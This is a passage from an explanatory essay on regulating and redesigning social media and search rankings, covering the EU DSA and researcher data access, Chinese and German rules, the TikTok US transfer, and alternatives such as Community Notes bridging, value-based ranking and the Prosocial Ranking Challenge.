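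Meta's commitments mostly concern how users report illegal posts, which will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*. The only commitment related to ranking will let users who appeal Meta's demotion of a post explain their case and attach files. A Commission spokesperson said companies hadn't offered strong enough commitments in the other open investigations.

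### What researchers can see

Outside researchers used to get much of their data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program request posts from a platform. Twitter gave academics generous free access until 2023, when Musk's management ended it and began charging large users from about $42,000 a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers, which excludes most newsrooms. The Commission's investigation of Meta still covers the lack of an effective tool for outsiders to monitor elections in real time.

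The old tools had limits too. CrowdTangle showed how many people reacted to a post but not how many saw it, so researchers couldn't use it to tell a popular post from one the ranking had promoted.

Researchers have increasingly turned to users for data. European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and they can donate that copy to a study. Volunteers can also install browser extensions that record what appears on their screens, as Milli and colleagues had them do. Both methods work without the company's permission, but volunteers aren't typical users. Extensions also generally miss what people see in phone apps, and they don't capture the candidate posts that the ranking system left out.

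Companies can also obstruct such projects. In the summer of 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political advertisements, saying the project endangered users' privacy. That summer AlgorithmWatch also ended a study of Instagram that used data from about 1,500 volunteers, saying Facebook had threatened action against it. Facebook denied making a threat.

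Article 40 creates two ways to get data from the company itself. Researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can request data that is already public, in real time where technically possible. For internal data, a national regulator has to approve the researchers first. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

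The route to internal data has the greater potential, because records of what users saw under different versions of a feed could supply the comparison missing from many arguments about harm. But the detailed rules took effect only in October 2025, and the article doesn't oblige a company to run a new experiment. The research must also concern risks in the EU, so this route wouldn't directly help anyone study what Facebook's ranking did in Ethiopia.

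### China, Germany and rules for Google

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022, before the DSA became law. Companies must explain the basic principles of their systems and let users turn off personalised recommendations. They may not use models that lead users into addiction. Providers of services that could shape public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the state, and in August 2022 the internet regulator published brief descriptions of the first 30.

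On paper, these rules resemble Articles 27 and 38, but they also require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and to display suitable content prominently on home pages and lists of trending searches. The government that receives the filings also decides which views deserve prominence, and no independent court or press is likely to challenge it. Under these conditions, disclosure to the state helps it control rankings and does little to make them accountable to users.

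Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 takes nearly the opposite approach. It covers search engines, social networks and other "media intermediaries" with more than a million monthly users in the country. They must publish their main criteria for selecting and presenting content, and how they weight them. Those with particular influence over the visibility of journalism may not systematically depart from their published criteria without good reason, or use criteria that unfairly hinder some outlets.

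An early dispute involved the German government. In November 2020 Google began showing information from the health ministry's website in prominent boxes above its results on illnesses. A regional media regulator opened a case under the treaty, and in February 2021 a Munich court stopped the arrangement under competition law after a private health site complained. Non-discrimination rules can limit a state's influence over a ranking as well as a company's. They are harder to apply to a learned feed, where a small publisher may lose visibility because users ignore it, possibly because they rarely see it.

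Competition regulators mainly ask whether Google treats businesses fairly. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest companies from ranking their own services above competitors' similar services, and requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. In March 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Google favoured its own shopping, travel and other services. That October, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set conduct rules for the company. In January 2026 the regulator proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, including in its AI-written answers, and to handle businesses' complaints properly.

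Self-preference is relatively easy to test, since a regulator can compare where Google puts its own hotel listings with where it puts a competitor's. News rankings are harder to test, because two newspapers aren't interchangeable and somebody has to judge which should come first. Even a ranking that treats every publisher fairly could serve readers badly.

### A new owner for TikTok's US algorithm

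In April 2024 the United States passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American service or see it banned. Congress feared that China could collect Americans' data and secretly influence what they watched. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the concern about data. A year later TikTok transferred control of its American data and algorithm to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and secure it in Oracle's cloud.

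Within days, users complained that videos critical of the Trump administration were getting no views. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Outsiders couldn't readily tell whether that explained every case, and many were suspicious because Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump. Retraining would have changed the feed even without interference, so a difference between the old and new feeds wouldn't prove manipulation.

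The transfer may have reduced China's ability to influence the feed, but it didn't give users or researchers a new way to inspect the feed. When a government changes who owns a platform, it changes who decides what the feed optimizes for, but it doesn't make that objective public.

### Does disclosure help spammers?

Companies have long argued, with some justification, that publishing a ranking's details would help people cheat it. PageRank was public, and people built networks of worthless pages to sell links. Even an honest publisher who learns that a reply counts for far more than a like has a reason to provoke replies.

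But secrecy doesn't stop people from gaming the rankings. Facebook hadn't published its weights, yet European political parties worked out from their own results that attacks brought them more engagement, and told the company so. Large publishers and parties have the resources for that kind of experiment and small ones mostly don't, so secrecy may favour those who are best at gaming the system.

Legislators can also limit what companies disclose and to whom. A 2019 EU regulation requires search engines to describe their main ranking criteria but exempts information that would let people deceive consumers by manipulating results. Under the DSA, companies give the most sensitive material to regulators and approved researchers. Limited disclosure seems a sensible compromise for signals that detect spam, which stop working once spammers know how to avoid them. The argument for hiding a feed's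 objective is weaker, because people who depend on the feed have good reason to know what it rewards.

### When does regulation become censorship?

A government that can demand changes to a ranking might use that power against its critics. The DSA's wording gives some cause for concern, because "negative effects on civic discourse" could describe lies about an election or merely an angry argument about immigration. A company that risks losing 6% of its turnover may demote lawful posts to be safe, even if nobody orders it to. Article 36 also lets the Commission require platforms to reduce their contribution to a serious threat to public security or health. This requirement can initially last up to three months, but the platforms choose the measures.

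In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, published a letter warning Musk about amplifying harmful content, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The letter gave critics a good example, though the Commission said it hadn't approved the timing or wording. According to Cyprus Mail's *Addictive TikTok charged with breaching EU rules* (2026), the American government has since called EU rules censorship and threatened tariffs. In December 2025 it barred Breton from entering the country.

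Defenders of the DSA reply that it doesn't generally make lawful speech illegal, and that companies must consider freedom of expression when they reduce risks and can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. They also point out that without regulation, a feed's owner still controls it and can promote or bury whatever he likes.

The objection applies to some provisions much more than others. A right to a chronological feed doesn't favour any opinion, and neither does researchers' access to data. Telling TikTok to stop using viewing time is more intrusive, and some views would probably gain from it, but the regulator doesn't choose which ones. Duties to protect civic discourse carry the greatest risk, because an official has to decide what counts as good discourse.

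Openness from the regulator as well as the company would also help in those cases. The Commission has published a summary of its findings against TikTok but not the underlying evidence, so outsiders have little basis for judging TikTok's claim that the findings are inaccurate.

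## Can feeds and search be ranked by other values?

Instead of ranking by viewing time or replies, researchers and companies have tried ranking by users' survey answers, agreement between people who usually disagree, values such as caring or tradition, and the judgement of news editors.

A chronological feed is the simplest alternative, but it makes people use a platform much less. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that in the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds cut time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw roughly 38% fewer posts a day. Most alternatives therefore keep predicted engagement and add other signals to it.

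### Surveys and quality signals

Many platforms already survey a small random sample of users, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time, and try to predict how a given user would answer. The prediction counts toward a post's score, along with predicted likes and replies. In the earlier example, a reply weight of 10 gave the festival photograph 0.20 and the remark about the mayor 0.54. Suppose the user has a 50% chance of calling the photograph worth her time and a 20% chance of saying so of the remark. If that answer has a weight of 2, the photograph scores 0.20 + 1.00 = 1.20 and the remark scores 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.94, so the photograph comes first.

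One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers, and so explained about 4% of the variation. Such predictions may be good enough to improve a feed on average, but they are a poor guide to what one person will think of one post.

Other signals measure the quality of an item regardless of who sees it. Google's raters help do this for search. YouTube lowered the scores of videos that its software classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

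Companies usually test a change for only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. On that schedule, YouTube would have seen the downside of its change but not the benefit. However, these results come from company statements and leaked documents, and a company has little reason to publicise a quality signal that drove users away.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) found in *What are you optimizing for?* that many such changes followed much the same procedure. Staff notice a problem and define it, people label examples of it, and a model trained on the labels raises or lowers items in the ranking. Facebook and the news app Flipboard reduced clickbait this way. Facebook also used ratings from professional fact-checkers and reports from users to improve accuracy. Spotify discussed diversity as exposure for lesser-known musicians, and counted a playlist as fair if it included artists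 at different levels of popularity. Researchers at the telecoms company Telefónica matched a health app's suggestions to users' personalities, for example by recommending social activities to extroverts, and found that this could improve wellbeing.

These cases show that a company can build a value into a working system, but they are weaker evidence that users benefit. The list also includes Facebook's "meaningful social interactions", a proxy for wellbeing, and Stray, Vendrov and colleagues note that Facebook had published nothing on whether wellbeing improved.

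### How Community Notes finds agreement

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree. The best-documented example is Community Notes, which X uses to add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and an algorithm decides which notes the public sees. Meta uses a similar system, according to *Community Notes* (2025). X's algorithm ranks notes rather than posts, but the same method could in principle rank a feed.

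At first, X showed a note if a large enough majority of raters found it helpful. A well-organised political side could therefore get its own notes published. On February 28, 2022, the company, then still called Twitter, switched to a method called matrix factorisation, which works as follows:

1. Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0 (*Community Notes by X*). The ratings form a table with a row for each contributor and a column for each note. Most of it is empty, because each person rates only a few notes.
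2. The program predicts each rating as

   rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(u) is the leniency of contributor u, and i(n) is the helpfulness of note n. The factor f(u) stands for the contributor's viewpoint and f(n) for the note's. The predicted rating goes up if they have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs.
3. The program adjusts all these numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings. It adds a penalty for large numbers, which is heavier for i(n) than for the factors, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can.
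4. X shows the note if i(n) is at least 0.40.

The program gives similar factors to people who have tended to rate the same notes the same way. It uses no labels for who is on the left or the right.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety of them have a factor of −1 and ten have a factor of +1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.3, assume everyone is equally lenient, and ignore the penalties.

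| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the group of 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Helpful ratings from the group of 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Share of all ratings that are helpful | 90% | 90% |
| Note's viewpoint, f(n) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, i(n) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which matches their ratings. For note B, it predicts 0.9 for both groups. A majority rule would treat both notes the same, but the bridging rule publishes only note B because the larger group's viewpoint accounts for much of note A's support.

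X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so outsiders can check the results. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. Nobody outside X can run the same check on its main feed.

### Accuracy, speed and reach

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that early studies found the notes about as accurate as professional fact-checks. The paper compares 8,805 notes from before and after the 2022 switch. After the switch, contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups, but the share of negative interactions between the groups rose from 32% to 39%.

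Ten independent evaluators also judged 160 of the notes. The later notes averaged 28.8 and the earlier ones 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that bridging improved the notes. The study also had no comparison group, and the pool of contributors was growing at the time, though the reduced split appeared among contributors active in both periods too.

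Slowness is a more serious weakness. Bertani and colleagues cite estimates that a note appears on average 26 hours after the post, and that half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If new reposts kept halving every six hours, about 95% of all reposts would come before the note. Posts get fewer reposts once they carry a note, and their authors are more likely to delete them. But only about 13% of posts for which somebody has written a note ever display one. After criticism of the delays, X announced a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

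Part of the delay comes from the method, since people from both sides have to rate a note before the program can detect agreement. Highly polarising posts also seem less likely to get a note that both sides accept, so a true correction that one side dislikes may never appear.

The algorithm can also treat an organized campaign as a change of opinion. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a conspiracy channel on the messaging app Telegram that asked more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note, which had already earned "helpful" status, lost it after about a day. X's algorithm also places contributors on a single spectrum of viewpoints, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), so it can't fully represent people who agree about taxes but disagree about a war.

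### Ranking by explicit values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a method that lets users choose values by name. The values come from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions another tool that reranks feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

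A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post on every value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The system then ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores, as X ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. Suppose a user sets caring at 1, achievement at 0.5 and wealth at −1. A post about nursing a sick parent that scores 5 for caring gets 5 points. A post about a bonus at work that scores 6 for achievement and 4 for wealth gets 3 − 4 = −1.

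On a set of 4,562 posts, the model's scores were slightly closer to the average human judgement than a typical individual's scores. The researchers then tested whether people could notice a change in the ranking of their own X feeds. In the first experiment, 141 Americans saw two versions of their feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

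In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feeds 73% of the time after changing one value, and about 62% after changing more than one. Some of the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders found the choice overwhelming.

Those 47 people mostly chose in line with the values they had reported in a questionnaire, though the match was loose (an average correlation of 0.39). X's own ranking had given most prominence to pleasure and novelty. The new feeds contained more of nearly every value on Schwartz's list. Concern for others increased most, followed by openness to change. Wealth, power and reputation increased less, as did tradition and security.

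The order of posts in the new feeds had almost no correlation with X's order. The researchers' conclusion that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see goes a little further than the evidence. People also want posts from friends and about their interests, which the value scores ignore, and participants used the feeds for only one session. The experiments show that people can steer a feed by values, but the studies didn't measure whether people would keep using it or how much engagement would fall.

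Other researchers chose one value for all users. In 2023 Chenyan Jia and colleagues turned a survey measure of anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, into instructions for a language model, which scored the posts in a simulated feed. Moving the most anti-democratic posts down the feed reduced hostility between supporters of the two American parties without measurably reducing engagement. Piccardi and colleagues later applied a similar measure to real feeds on X.

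### What the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cost

The six-month Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives the best independent evidence on engagement. Stray and colleagues chose three of their five rankings through a competition among researchers. One of these, Diverse Approval, applied bridging by replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Another inserted posts that contradicted political stereotypes, such as a post in which a liberal took a conservative position.

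Across all five rankings, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. One of the five, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X. The overall increase there suggests that X's own ranking wasn't maximizing use, so a company can't assume that any departure from its own ranking will lose users. But these figures exclude phone use, which may have risen or fallen in response.

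Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two rankings, the one that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Adding news also reduced dislike between the parties, so a ranking can improve how people feel about their opponents while making the feed less pleasant to read. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced dislike by a similar amount without clearly worsening users' experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

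### News organisations' own recommenders

A newspaper that builds a recommender already has editors who can say what the system should prioritize. *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch financial daily, had a system that predicted which articles each reader would click. Its developers, data scientists and journalists agreed that recommendations should be fresh and sometimes surprising. Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020), in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, tested freshness with 1,108 readers in late 2019. They ranked articles by a score that gave equal weight to the reader's predicted interest and how recently the paper had published the article.

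The table shows how accurately each version ranked the articles that people went on to click, where 1 would be perfect.

| Place on the website | Original ranking | With freshness added |
|---|---|---|
| News from the last 24 hours | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Articles missed last week | 0.547 | 0.534 |
| Full list of recommendations | 0.498 | 0.474 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Lu and colleagues conclude that a newspaper can add an editorial value without losing accuracy. But the test was mild, because freshness is the value least likely to conflict with clicks on a news site. The published formula also counts hours from the start of the test, so the bonus for newer articles shrank as the days passed. By the tenth day, an article had an advantage of less than 0.01 over one published a day earlier.

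The researchers left out diversity partly for technical reasons. A system can work out an article's age from that article alone, but it has to compare the articles in a list to judge whether the list is varied.

An earlier test with 115 readers did provide evidence about variety. The editors' front page featured about 30% of the day's articles. Each reader's top five recommendations covered about 12%, but all the readers' recommendations together covered 77%. Personalisation therefore gave more articles an audience but left readers with fewer articles in common.

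The readers had no part in choosing freshness. Harambam, Helberger and van Hoboken proposed letting readers switch between recommender "personae", ready-made recommenders with different aims. One might recommend unfamiliar subjects and another opposing opinions. Picking a persona would be easier than setting 19 sliders, though the news organisation would still decide which personae to offer.

### Controls that few people use

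Most platforms already have some controls, such as buttons for muting a word or seeing less of a subject. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people tend to use them, but that the choices of those who do are a good guide to quality. Switching to a different feed may be more popular. About a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' study had already done so, although people who volunteer for a study of feeds may be unusually interested in feeds.

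People may rarely use feed controls because the controls have little effect, not because they are content with what they see. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with more than 20,000 volunteers. It estimated that "Dislike" prevented only 12% of unwanted recommendations and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

The social network Bluesky lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have built, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help people make their own. A birdwatcher can follow a feed of bird photographs, and a group of scientists can run one for their field. Because people other than the company hosting the posts can rank them, a user can reject a ranking without leaving the network her friends use. But the number of feeds available doesn't show how many people use them, and someone who never changes the default gets little from the choice.

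### Who should choose?

Each of these methods depends on someone's decision, such as the weight given to a survey answer, the 0.40 threshold for notes or the half share for freshness. People disagree about what deserves prominence, so it matters who makes these decisions.

If each user chooses, a person who values tradition and one who values novelty can both get what they want, but one person's feed also affects other people. The feeds that Milli and colleagues rebuilt around users' wishes still contained attacks on the other side, and the people under attack had no say in what those feeds showed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far a user can depart from the rest of the population on any value, but someone would have to set the limits.

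Professional editors have experience judging what the public needs to know. It was reasonable for a Dutch newspaper to ask its own journalists for that judgement, because readers who dislike it can buy another paper. Users can't leave a platform so easily if all their friends are on it. Unelected editors there would also decide how prominently thousands of competing publishers appear.

The public could also decide together how to rank. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe a food delivery charity whose donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences. Each model ranked the possible decisions, each decision earned points for its place in each ranking, and the decision with the most points won. People thought the new system was fairer, and it distributed the food better. But everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it. A platform's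 users don't share an aim like that, and there are too many of them to consult this way. Whoever selected a smaller group and wrote its questions could steer the result, and a majority might vote to rank a minority's concerns low.

That leaves the companies, which make most of these decisions now. They have the data, and they can test a change and reverse it quickly. Writers in Lawfare who have long worked in and studied large platforms argue that companies don't pursue engagement alone, because a platform has to stay healthy to last. YouTube's experience with tabloid-style videos supports this argument, but it doesn't help when a value keeps reducing engagement, as Zuckerberg's condition on Anna Stepanov's proposal showed. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues add that designers tend to notice the problems that affect them and people they know, and that their own moral views shape the solutions.

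A sensible division would let users decide what mostly affects themselves, such as how much sport or novelty they see, and let some public process set limits on what affects others. Companies would run the tests and publish the results. People would still disagree about which choices mostly affect the user. A reader who mutes every post about immigration may consider it a matter of taste, while an immigrant may think her neighbours ought to know what is happening to her.
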